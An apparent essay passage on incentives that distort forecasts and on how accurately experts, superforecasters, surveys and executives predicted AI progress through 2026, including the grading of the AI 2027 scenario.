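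Audiences don't seem to demand certainty, however. *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) reports 11 studies in which 4,806 people forecast an uncertain event after receiving advice. People preferred confident advisers to those who said they were "not sure". But they didn't judge advisers more harshly for giving a range or a numerical probability, and when they had to choose between two advisers, they were more likely to choose the one whose advice was uncertain. One exception, according to Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*, was that people disliked it when a confident-sounding adviser added "probably". Gaertig and Simmons (2023) found that in all but one of their studies, people tended to follow a numerical estimate more often when it came with a confidence interval.

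Forecasters who claim that the public won't listen to probabilities have little evidence for this. They can sound confident and still say 70%. Forecasters gain most from false confidence when the audience can't check the outcome for years, or at all, as with most long-range forecasts about technology.

### Prizes for coming first

Contests can distort forecasts even when the contestants don't care about the subject. Proper scoring rules reward honesty on average, but a forecaster wins a contest by scoring better than everyone else, and exaggerating can make that more likely.

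Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, give an example with one question and two forecasters. Dora thinks an event has an 80% chance and expects Carl to say 90%. If she says 80%, she will beat him only if the event doesn't happen, so she has a 20% chance of winning. If she says 91%, she will win whenever the event happens, so her chance is 80%. If Carl expects this, he has a reason to say 92%.

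Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 college basketball prediction contest on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions. He did so by modeling both the games and his rivals' likely submissions, then searching for the submission with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

Contestants also have a reason to keep useful information from their rivals. Sempere and Lawsen suggest this may be why most forecasts on Good Judgment Open have no explanation.

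Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024) prove in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* that these distortions can persist however many questions a contest has, though people often assume otherwise. They persist because a forecaster who is far ahead has a reason to be too cautious. Suppose a contest has ten questions, and an expert knows that each event has a 90% chance. Her only rival knows nothing and always says 50%. If she says 90% every time, she wins outright as long as no more than two events fail to happen, which has a 93% chance. If she says 70%, she still wins outright after three failures, and her chance rises to 99%. Her expected Brier score gets worse, from 0.09 to 0.13, but she cares only about winning. Monroe and colleagues compare her to a sports team that slows the game down to protect its lead.

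They also show that two contestants will be roughly honest if each is unsure enough about how good the other is. Otherwise, contestants who are behind are likely to exaggerate, and a clear leader is likely to give probabilities closer to 50% than they believe.

Witkowski and colleagues propose choosing the winner by a lottery in which better forecasters have better odds. Each of the n contestants starts with a 1/n chance, which the organiser adjusts:

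chance of winning = 1/n + (1/n) × (own score − average score of the others)

The score here can be 1 minus the Brier score, so higher is better. If Dora says 80% and Carl says 90%, Dora's chance of winning is 48.5% if the event happens and 58.5% if it doesn't. Since she thinks the event is 80% likely, she expects to win 50.5% of the time. If she said 95% instead, she would expect to win 49.4% of the time. Honesty is her best strategy because the scoring rule is proper and she can affect only her own score.

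The disadvantage is that luck matters much more. With 300 contestants, even a perfect forecaster has at most a 2 in 300 chance of winning. Witkowski and colleagues prove that a contest must pick its winner partly by chance if honesty is always to be strictly better than every alternative.

Their second design holds a separate lottery for each question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. If the questions are independent, the most accurate forecaster becomes almost certain to win as the number of questions grows, but that number has to be large. If one of two forecasters is perfect and the other is always off by 10 points, the perfect one wins each lottery only 50.5% of the time. It takes about 40,000 questions for that advantage to equal two standard deviations, compared with 400 when the organiser compares Brier scores.

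### Forecasts that change the outcome

The proof that the Brier score rewards honesty assumes that an event's probability stays the same whatever the forecaster says, but some forecasts change it. Sempere and Lawsen give the example of Ebola, where different forecasts may provoke different responses, so the most accurate forecast may not be the one that leads to the fewest deaths.

Suppose an outbreak has an 80% chance of becoming an epidemic if a health agency announces a 0% chance. For every ten percentage points the agency adds to its forecast, people take more care, which lowers the true chance by six points. Now suppose a bank has a 10% chance of failing if a prominent analyst announces a 0% chance. For every ten points the analyst adds, more depositors withdraw their money, which raises the true chance by eight points.

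| Announced chance | True chance of epidemic | Agency's expected Brier score | True chance of bank failure | Analyst's expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 0.80 | 10% | 0.10 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 100% | 20% | 0.80 | 90% | 0.10 |

To get a good score, the agency should forecast a 50% chance of an epidemic, but to prevent one it should forecast 100%, and it will probably look alarmist afterwards. The analyst gets the worst expected score by forecasting a 50% chance that the bank will fail, even though that is the only forecast that matches the chance it produces. Calling the bank safe or doomed is equally good for the analyst's score, but an analyst who has bet against the bank's shares will prefer to call it doomed.

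Company forecasts can also help bring about what they predict. Founders who convince investors and engineers that a product will exist next year may get the money and staff they need to build it. In *Fool Me Once*, Cooper, Hamman and Weber (2020) studied a similar situation in an experiment. A leader had private information about how profitable a joint investment would be and could recommend it to followers. Investing was worth more to each person if others invested too, and often benefited the leader more than the followers. To stay credible, leaders sometimes did not recommend investments that might have benefited them. This restraint depends on followers learning how earlier advice turned out.

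Someone can also make money by changing other people's forecasts. In July 2017 an outfit called Delphi Analytica released a poll that put the singer Kid Rock ahead of Michigan's senator Debbie Stabenow by 30% to 26%. Sempere and Lawsen treat the poll as a fake. According to a news report they quote, a share on the betting site PredictIt that would pay $1 if Stabenow won re-election fell from 78 cents to as low as 63 after the poll came out, and ended the day at 70. Anyone who knew the poll was fake could have bought at the bottom and sold a few hours later. The political scientist Michael McDonald thought the people behind the poll mainly wanted to cause mischief.

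A grader can avoid the problem by asking forecasters to seal their predictions until after the event, but then nobody can use them as warnings. For public warnings, the forecaster can give two forecasts, one for if people act and one for if they don't. This also makes it harder to credit the warning whenever the disaster doesn't happen.

### Why a motive does not refute a forecast

If readers dismissed every forecast from someone with a stake, they would have few left, especially on AI. AI companies gain when people expect rapid progress. Sceptics such as Zitron have large audiences who want to hear that the companies are wrong. Organisations that warn about AI catastrophe rely on donations that would probably stop if the donors stopped worrying.

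Marcus wants newspapers that publish executives' predictions to report their conflicts of interest and past records. This is a good idea, and newspapers should do the same for critics such as Marcus, whose own audience is largely sceptical of the AI industry. He predicted that Tesla's million robotaxis won't arrive in 2026 either, which anyone can check when the year ends.

A motive to make a forecast weakens it as evidence but doesn't make it evidence for the opposite. Suppose a chief executive would promise a launch within a year 95% of the time if the product were on schedule, and 80% of the time if it weren't. A listener who gave the product a 50% chance of being on schedule should raise that to about 54% after hearing the promise, or lower it to 20% if the executive announced a delay instead. Statements against a forecaster's interests are therefore much stronger evidence than statements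 that serve them.

Having a stake in the outcome also doesn't always skew a forecast in the expected direction. The economist Takatoshi Ito found that exchange-rate forecasts tended to favour whatever would benefit the forecaster's employer. Laster and colleagues looked for the same pattern in forecasts of economic growth and found little sign of it. The employer's industry explained less than 1% of the variation in whether people forecast above or below the consensus. They warn that this may be partly because the industries in their study all benefit from growth, whereas importers and exporters want exchange rates to move in opposite directions.

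Forecasters sometimes hold a belief before they have a stake in it. People who think AI is dangerous are more likely to join a safety organisation, and people who think it will soon be valuable are more likely to start a company. A reader can check whether a forecaster made similar predictions before having anything to gain, and whether the predictions changed when the stake changed.

### Disclosure, bets and pay tied to accuracy

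Disclosing a conflict of interest shows readers which way a forecast may be biased, but not by how much. It can even make advice worse. In an experiment that Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore published in 2005, people estimated the value of the coins in a jar with help from advisers who earned more when the estimates were high. Advisers who had to disclose this incentive gave higher figures than advisers who didn't, and the people they advised didn't discount the advice enough. Disclosure is more useful alongside a track record, because a reader who knows that an analyst's past forecasts were 10% too high on average can adjust the next one.

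Forecasters who bet lose money when they are wrong, and the odds they accept are some evidence of what they believe. Someone who risks $200 to win $100 should think they have at least a two-in-three chance of winning, if they care only about the bet's payoff. But a bet also brings publicity. Suppose a pundit publicly gives an event a 70% chance but privately believes 30%. By the pundit's private estimate, an even bet of $1,000 on the event would lose $400 on average, but looking bold could make up for that by bringing in one extra speaking fee of more than $400.

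It is even harder to bet on a catastrophe, because nobody could collect the winnings. In 2017 Caplan, the economist who criticised Tetlock's questions, found a way to bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who expects advanced AI to kill everyone. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 immediately, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if the world has not ended by 1 January 2030. If the world survives, the bet amounts to a thirteen-year loan at about 5.5% a year above inflation. Someone willing to borrow at that rate could take Yudkowsky's side without expecting a catastrophe, so the terms are weak evidence of how likely either man thinks one is.

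Employers can pay forecasters according to a proper scoring rule, but the payment has to be large compared with what the forecaster gains from shading. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has probability p and states q. The employer deducts B dollars times the Brier score from the forecaster's pay, so shading costs B(q − p)² on average. The forecaster also earns K dollars times q from elsewhere, such as commissions that rise with the stated probability, so shading brings in K(q − p). The forecaster does best by stating:

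q = p + K / (2B)

Suppose an analyst earns an extra $1,000 for every ten points added to the forecast, so K is $10,000. If B is $100,000, the analyst will overstate the probability by 5 points. If B is $10,000, the analyst will overstate it by 50 points, or forecast 100% if adding 50 points would exceed that. Because the Brier score penalises small errors lightly, no affordable value of B will eliminate exaggeration.

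Investors who rely on a chief executive's public forecasts usually have no such arrangement. The pay award that Tesla's shareholders approved for Musk in November 2025 includes a target of one million robotaxis in commercial operation. That target gives him a reason to build robotaxis but not to predict accurately when they will arrive.

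## How well people have forecast AI progress

On questions about AI's abilities that have settled since 2022, most forecasters expected slower progress than occurred, and superforecasters were often further off than AI experts. A reader might have guessed that most forecasts were too optimistic, because executives who sell AI gain when people expect it to improve quickly.

In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 published predictions of when human-level AI would arrive and concluded that experts' predictions looked like everyone else's. AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, later noticed that the public dataset did not record who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had misread a column for how each person had arrived at their prediction, in which "expert authority" was one possible entry. They accepted the correction. Even without the mistake, the comparison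 would have shown only whether the two groups gave similar dates, not which group was more accurate.

### AI researchers and a famous mathematics problem

In December 2024 AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 researchers who had published at top AI conferences, and released the results in 2026. One question asked when AI would solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize Problem. The median answer was about 2054, according to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. In September 2026 OpenAI published its AI's solution to one of the Millennium Prize Problems, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow. By October AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems.

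The median researcher's forecast was about 28 years too late. We can't tell from a median date how likely the researchers thought an early solution was, but we can estimate it roughly. Someone who thought a solution was equally likely every year, with a 50% chance by 2054, would have put the chance of one by September 2026 at about 4%.

Researchers had given a similar answer a year earlier. VentureBeat reports that in the 2023 survey they expected such a solution to take 27 years, or until about 2050. The next year's median date was about four years later than that, though AI had improved a great deal in the meantime. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that expert surveys may attract too many people who are optimistic about the field, and that answers change substantially with the wording. If optimists were overrepresented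 here, researchers in general may have been even further off.

Other groups did little better. The Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) since the summer of 2025. The panel's median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2027. Todd, a writer on AI who also forecasts for the panel, gave 7% by December 2027. In the summer of 2026, Alexander reports, top human and AI forecasters still gave only a 5% chance for that year. Mathematicians had solved one of the seven problems since the prize began in 2000, a rate of about 4% a year, so 5% is roughly what someone would forecast from the human record alone.

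The researcher Aidan McLau erred in the other direction. In 2024 he put a 60% chance on one of OpenAI's models solving a Millennium problem in 2025. Jessica Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly collection of graded forecasts, marks the prediction false. His Brier score was 0.36, while a forecast of 1% scored 0.0001. But OpenAI's solution came only about nine months after his deadline, so anyone who relied on his date would have been much better prepared than someone who relied on the survey.

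### A tournament on catastrophic risks

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts answered 172 questions about threats such as pandemics, nuclear war and AI. By 2025, 38 questions had settled, including four about AI's abilities. For those four, the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcome.

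| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The progress surprised both groups, the superforecasters more than the experts. But over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of the educated public. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a rule that predicted no change or one that extended the current trend.

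The institute explains that the simple rules did well because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. Expecting little change works well on such questions and probably helped superforecasters earn their records in earlier tournaments, but it tends to produce poor forecasts about a technology that is improving fast.

The participants were too optimistic about two climate technologies. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, when superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. On both AI and climate technology, the experts expected more progress in their own field than the superforecasters did. This made them less wrong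 about AI but more wrong about climate technology, so their better result on AI doesn't prove that they were better forecasters.

Forecasters had made the same underestimate earlier. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt paid forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict AI's scores on four benchmarks. The first year's results were at the far upper end of what they had thought possible. In 2023 Steinhardt compared several groups' forecasts with the later results, and Metaculus's crowd was among the best calibrated. The calibration check on Metaculus's own AI questions also counts in the crowd's favour, although its Brier score on those questions was unimpressive.

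### The LEAP panel

The LEAP panel includes AI scientists, economists, industry leaders, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public. Its forecasts are recent, but several have already resolved or been overtaken. The figures for the two benchmarks in this table are Todd's own forecasts, which were higher than most of the panel's.

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
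| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Longest software task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3.4 hours (experts) or 3.5 hours (superforecasters) by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
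| Share of work that people do with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The third row comes from METR, which measures the longest software tasks that AI can complete reliably, based on how long they would take a skilled person. When the panel began answering on 20 April 2026, the longest was 1.5 hours. The panel's answers allowed for a little more than a doubling by the end of the year. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model that was already double the starting figure, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Part of this jump is due to when METR tested the model rather than when AI gained the ability. Todd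 had forecast six hours by the end of the year.

Even the more optimistic superforecasters were cautious about AI's progress in programming. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, only the most optimistic quarter of superforecasters expected AI to score at least 60% on LiveCodeBench Pro's hard problems by 2030.

Panel members rate how important AI will be by 2040 on a scale where 7 means the technology of a decade, such as credit cards, and 8 means the technology of a century, such as electricity. Between the summer of 2025 and May 2026, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. One upward revision is consistent with good forecasting, because people should change their minds when evidence arrives. But forecasters who keep revising in the same direction could have predicted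 their next revision, so they should have made it already.

### A survey that came close

Some forecasters were much more accurate. At the end of 2024 the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked the public to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025, and 421 people answered. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, compared the median answers with the results.

| Question | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
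|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks (human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, fixing faults in real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
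| Americans who call computers or technology the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasters were almost exactly right on FrontierMath and RE-Bench, 20 points too low on Cybench and 7 points too high on SWE-Bench Verified. Epoch AI thinks they missed on Cybench partly because few of them extended the existing trend. Many also expected AI companies to avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test. They were 13 points too low on OSWorld. The miss was smaller in Epoch AI's original review, which used a result of 66.3% that was later raised.

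The AI Digest's respondents were an unusual group. It recruited them mainly through its newsletter and posts on X, and half of them expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Those who expected such machines by 2030 did no better than those who expected them later, so the group's good results on benchmarks don't show that believing in rapid progress makes people better forecasters. Shortly after the survey opened, OpenAI announced a model called o3 that raised the FrontierMath record from 2% to 24%. Many respondents answered after that and had much less of the increase left to predict, an advantage the LEAP panel lacked.

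The respondents did worse at predicting the risk levels AI companies would assign to their own models. At the time, OpenAI rated its models' danger in four areas, and respondents estimated the probability that each rating would rise. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose, and OpenAI dropped the fourth area, persuasion. The Brier score for the three forecasts is (0.4² + 0.35² + 0.7²) / 3, or about 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 earned by forecasting 50% each time.

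The respondents' largest error was underestimating revenue, even though they were among the world's most enthusiastic forecasters of AI. The survey's starting figure was out of date, since the companies' revenue had already reached about $6.4 billion by December 2024. But many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, and even tripling $6.4 billion would have given only $19.2 billion. Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the survey, wrote in Planned Obsolescence that she had also been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue.

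### Claims by executives and critics

Survey respondents all answer the same question, but public figures choose what to predict. They also rarely give a probability, so a grader has to decide what they meant.

| Who | Claim | Deadline | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, 2016 | Deep learning will do better than radiologists, so people should stop training them | 2021 | The number of American radiologists rose |
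| Elon Musk, 2024 | AI will probably be smarter than any single human | End of 2025 | It wasn't |
| Sam Altman, January 2025 | The first AI agents may "join the workforce" | End of 2025 | Agents wrote much of the code at some companies |
| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | AI will write 90% of code | September 2025 | Some teams at his company reached 90%, but the whole company did not |
| Eric Schmidt, 2025 | AI will probably match world-class mathematicians | Within a year | AI solved a Millennium problem in September 2026 |
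| Gary Marcus, 2025 | Schmidt's forecast is "pure fantasy" | The same | The same |

Hinton, a computer scientist whose work helped make deep learning possible, called it "completely obvious" that software would do better than radiologists. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026), a website that scores prominent predictions, marks this forecast as a miss because the number of radiologists rose from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023. That increase is evidence against his advice to stop training radiologists, which was plainly bad, since the United States now has a shortage. It doesn't show whether the forecast was wrong, because software could read scans better than doctors while hospitals kept hiring doctors for the rest of the job. A grader should score the advice and the forecast separately.

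Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of the code in three to six months and "may" be writing essentially all of it in twelve months. He didn't say whose code, and people have graded the prediction in at least four ways. In the autumn of 2025 The Information asked Anthropic's own chatbot, Claude, to grade it. Claude gave it an F, estimating that AI was generating about 40% of all code.

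Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* interpreted Amodei's prediction in the way most favourable to him, as a claim about code at Anthropic. It estimated that, just over seven months after the prediction, AI was writing about half of the lines that Anthropic's engineers added to shared code, although a few teams had reached 90%. Amodei had told an interviewer that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then added that it applied to many teams and "not uniformly". Redwood, an AI safety organisation, was more troubled by his reluctance to admit that the prediction was wrong than by the error itself.

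Redwood Research also estimated the size of the error. It read Amodei as giving about a 65% chance that AI would write 90% of the code within six months, which left about 35% for what happened. It guessed that its own forecast would have scored a little over one bit higher than his, meaning that it would have given the actual outcome slightly more than twice as much probability, or over 70%. But Redwood Research hadn't written down a probability beforehand, so this comparison is a guess made after the fact.

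Its forecast that the milestone would take nine to fifteen months looks good. Fortune (2026) reports that in January 2026, ten months after Amodei's prediction, the Anthropic engineer Boris Cherny said AI was writing "pretty much 100%" of the company's code. Cherny also has a stake, and may have counted differently. Still, Amodei's prediction was probably only about four months too early for his own company, but much further off for the world's code. Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) revisited the prediction after a year and concluded that it had not been far wrong, though the blogger had expected to laugh at it.

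Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, also used the word "may", and wrote only of the "first" agents. Read literally, his claim needed only one working agent to be correct. Cherny said that AI had been writing all of his code since about November 2025, which would qualify. AI Forecast Ledger counts the claim as a miss, which is fair if Altman meant that agents would change how most companies work. Because the claim can be scored either way, it isn't very useful as a forecast.

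Musk's claim is easier to judge. Taylor rates it "mostly false" because AI was already better than people at some tasks and much worse at others. In 2025 Musk said that superintelligence, which he defined as being smarter than any human at anything, might come that year, or if not, "next year for sure". This was a harder claim than the one he had missed, and he made it with more certainty.

Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, deserves the most credit of this group because he expected what nearly all the researchers and panels missed. Todd dates Schmidt's forecast to July 2025. If the year began then, OpenAI's proof came about two months late. There is no agreed test for a "world-class mathematician", but a system that solves a Millennium problem can hardly be said to fall far short. Marcus was wrong to call this forecast fantasy. He correctly forecast that year that, by the end of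 2025, no single AI system would solve more than four of the tasks he had set for a bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage.

### Why two reviews of the same period disagree

Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most over the previous 18 months, that AI experts underestimated it less, and that company leaders slightly overestimated it. He writes that it would have worked well to assume that whatever the leaders promised in six months would take six to eighteen. He also thinks that AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid progress, was among the most accurate forecasts, although Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimate in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that actual progress was only about 75% as fast as the scenario predicted.

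AI Forecast Ledger reports that one of five settled forecasts came true, which makes it look as though people wildly exaggerate AI progress. Taylor's collection gives the same impression. Of its 12 graded predictions about 2025, one was correct, one was partly correct and ten were false. Nine of the false ones overestimated progress.

Suppose 1,000 people each guess how long AI will take to reach some milestone, with 100 guessing one year, 100 guessing two years, and so on up to ten. If AI reaches it in the fourth year, 600 of them expected it too late. But a website that records only the most striking claims will pick the people who guessed one or two years, all of whom expected it too soon.

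The results also depend on when the forecasts are graded. At the end of the third year, 300 of the forecasts have passed their deadlines, and all of them predicted the milestone too early. Nobody can yet show that the forecasts with later dates are wrong. When AI reaches the milestone the next year, 600 of them turn out to have predicted it too late.

AI Forecast Ledger is close to the first situation. It logs what it calls "the loudest public predictions", and all five settled ones had deadlines of 2021 or 2025. One open prediction, that human-level AI is about a decade away, could prove too slow only if human-level AI arrives sooner. Todd wrote in October 2026, just after AI's successes in mathematics had shown many forecasts to be too slow. He may also have been drawn to such examples because he had argued in March 2025 that human-level AI had a significant chance of arriving by 2030.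 In his favour, he lists his own errors, and the LEAP and tournament questions that make up much of his evidence were chosen before anyone knew the answers.

AI Forecast Ledger's 20% would be weak evidence even without this problem, because if each of five forecasts had an even chance of coming true, one or none would do so about 19% of the time. The list also changed from twelve forecasts on 15 August 2026 to eleven on 4 September, which no longer included one about AI agents earning revenue.

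Its single hit shows another weakness. The site credits Eliezer Yudkowsky with predicting that AI would win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, based on a bet with the researcher Paul Christiano in which Yudkowsky put the chance at more than 16% and Christiano at less than 8%. Yudkowsky did better than Christiano, and much better than the superforecasters' 2.3%, but he didn't say that a gold medal was likely.

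### Slower effects on the economy

Forecasts of AI's effect on the whole economy have held up better than forecasts of its abilities. Most forecasters expected little effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd, who expected the same, says there has been little. This is a small success, since someone who always predicted no change would also have been right.

The effects may be larger in narrower groups. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) summarises a Stanford study from August 2026, in which employment of young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 19% relative to less exposed ones. A fall like that can be serious for new graduates and still barely show in national figures.

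Respondents to the AI Digest's survey expected public concern about technology to rise about nine times as much as it did, measured from 2024's average of 0.45%. Forecasters seem less likely to underestimate the pace of change where AI's effects depend on people changing their habits or opinions. Epoch AI quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel as saying that models become more impressive at the rate optimists predict, but more useful at the slower rate sceptics predict.

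Revenue is a partial exception, because customers paid AI companies far more than forecasters expected. But the $100 billion a year that OpenAI and Anthropic were earning by July 2026 would be only about a third of one percent of US GDP, even if every customer were American. Revenue can therefore exceed every forecast for several years before it noticeably affects GDP.

### One mistake or many

The forecasts that underestimated the speed of AI progress may add up to less evidence than they seem to, because most depended on the same AI models. If the four AI questions in the 2022 tournament were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four outcomes, and the experts' about 1 in 500, so the results would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. If the four were really one event, to which the superforecasters gave about 10% and the experts about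 25%, the results would favour the experts by only 2.5 to 1. The true ratio is between the two, probably nearer the second, since one family of techniques drove all four results.

Todd's account of his own errors also points to a common cause. Progress sped up in 2024, but in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend would last. He often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one, but progress stayed on the new one. He also underrated how quickly benchmark scores rise once they start. On the curve that scores tend to follow, going from 2% to 4% is about as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, so someone who expects a score to rise from 4% by only another two points will guess far too low. By the end of 2025 he had corrected both errors, and he says his forecasts then improved.

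However, a single mistake about 2024 can't explain all the low forecasts. Hypermind's forecasters were too low in 2022, two years before the faster trend began, and the tournament's participants made their forecasts the same year. LEAP's members were too low in 2025 and 2026, when they could have known about both earlier results. The mistakes within each period are closely related, but the same error in three periods suggests that many forecasters tend to expect AI progress to slow down.

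Alexander calls AI a "forecasting anomaly", but reports that some experts don't think there is a problem. They think good forecasters can use sound methods and still be surprised. This is a reasonable explanation for any one surprise, but it gets harder to believe as surprises accumulate.

Suppose a reader starts out 80% sure that the forecasters are unbiased. Outcomes that an unbiased group thinks are 10% likely happen one time in ten, but if the group habitually underestimates progress, they might happen half the time. After one such surprise, the reader should be about 44% sure that the group is unbiased. After two independent surprises, the reader should be 14% sure, and after three, 3%. The conclusion therefore depends on how many of the surprises were independent. Three seems a fair count, one for each period, though people also remember the surprises and forget the AI questions on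 which forecasters did well. Bad luck probably explains part of the record but is unlikely to explain most of it.

The forecasts LEAP's members made in spring 2026 will be a better test, because they were higher than before and the members knew by then how often other forecasters had been too low. If most of these forecasts still turn out too low, luck will be a very weak explanation for the errors.

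## Judging AI timelines before their dates arrive

An AI timeline, a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability, may take years to settle, and companies and governments have to decide how much to trust it before then. They can grade the claims that come due early, look at how the forecaster revises the date, test whether it is consistent with the forecaster's other predictions, and examine the calculation behind it. They can also score forecasters on how well they predict one another's forecasts. Each of these checks can expose a particular kind of mistake, but none can show that a date is right.

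### Grading the claims that come due first

The best-known timeline built for this kind of checking is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). It describes a fictional company, OpenBrain, that automates its programming, then its research, and reaches superintelligence during 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, founded the AI Futures Project to produce it. The scenario contains dozens of claims about 2025 and 2026, so readers could start grading it within months.

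| Claim | Scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-Bench Verified, up from 72% | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| A $500 billion valuation for the leading company | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion |
| Gap between the best Chinese and American models, mid-2026 | About six months | About seven months |
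| China merges its AI projects into one national effort | Mid-2026 | No sign of it by August 2026 |

In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo converted each of fifteen numerical claims into a pace, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. Seven of the claims concerned computing power, so they averaged by category to keep that subject from dominating, and got an overall pace of about 65%. A plain average gives 75%, and the median is 84%. They published the lowest of the three figures and explained why, which is the opposite of what Kurzweil did with his own record.

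A critic on the blog Second Thoughts objected that even 65% was too generous, because it rested mainly on benchmark scores and data centres. The measure closest to the scenario's argument is how much AI speeds up AI research, and progress on it was only 17% of what the team had predicted.

By July the team had raised its estimate to about 75%, and the AI Futures Project's August grading gave 70% to 90%. Part of the rise may come from the method, since the August grading dropped old predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores on which the scenario had done badly. The scenario's largest remaining miss was public concern about AI. The team suspects it chose the wrong survey, because AI seems much more prominent than a year earlier but that survey shows no change.

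A small difference in the pace of progress can move an event's date by months. If a scenario places an event 20 months after publication, it would arrive after about 27 months at 75% of the predicted pace and after about 33 months at 60%. By the team's own conversion, full automation of coding would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% and in early 2028 at 60%.

The conversion assumes a constant pace, and within three months there was evidence that the pace had changed. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026) calculated that this put AI's contribution five months ahead of the scenario. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, and the lead would be smaller at the low end. But the scenario's later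 events depend on AI accelerating research, so this estimate bears more directly on the date than benchmark scores do.

A more basic weakness of grading early claims is that forecasters with very different dates may make similar predictions about the next two years. Suppose someone who expects superintelligence in 2028 gives an 80% chance to a certain benchmark score, and someone who expects it in 2045 gives 60%. If AI reaches the score, the result favours the first forecaster by only 4 to 3. The most useful early claims are those on which forecasters with rival timelines disagree.

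A missed date can also be weaker evidence against a forecaster than it seems. The team explained that 2027 was its most likely single year, and that its medians, the dates by which it saw a 50% chance, were later. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 5% chance of happening in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, and spreads the other 50% thinly over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is the end of 2029. If the event doesn't happen in 2027, the forecaster has missed only on an outcome they gave a 20% chance. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* told readers at the time to treat the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile fast case. Several newspapers nonetheless compared the team's original most likely year with a newer median and reported a long delay.

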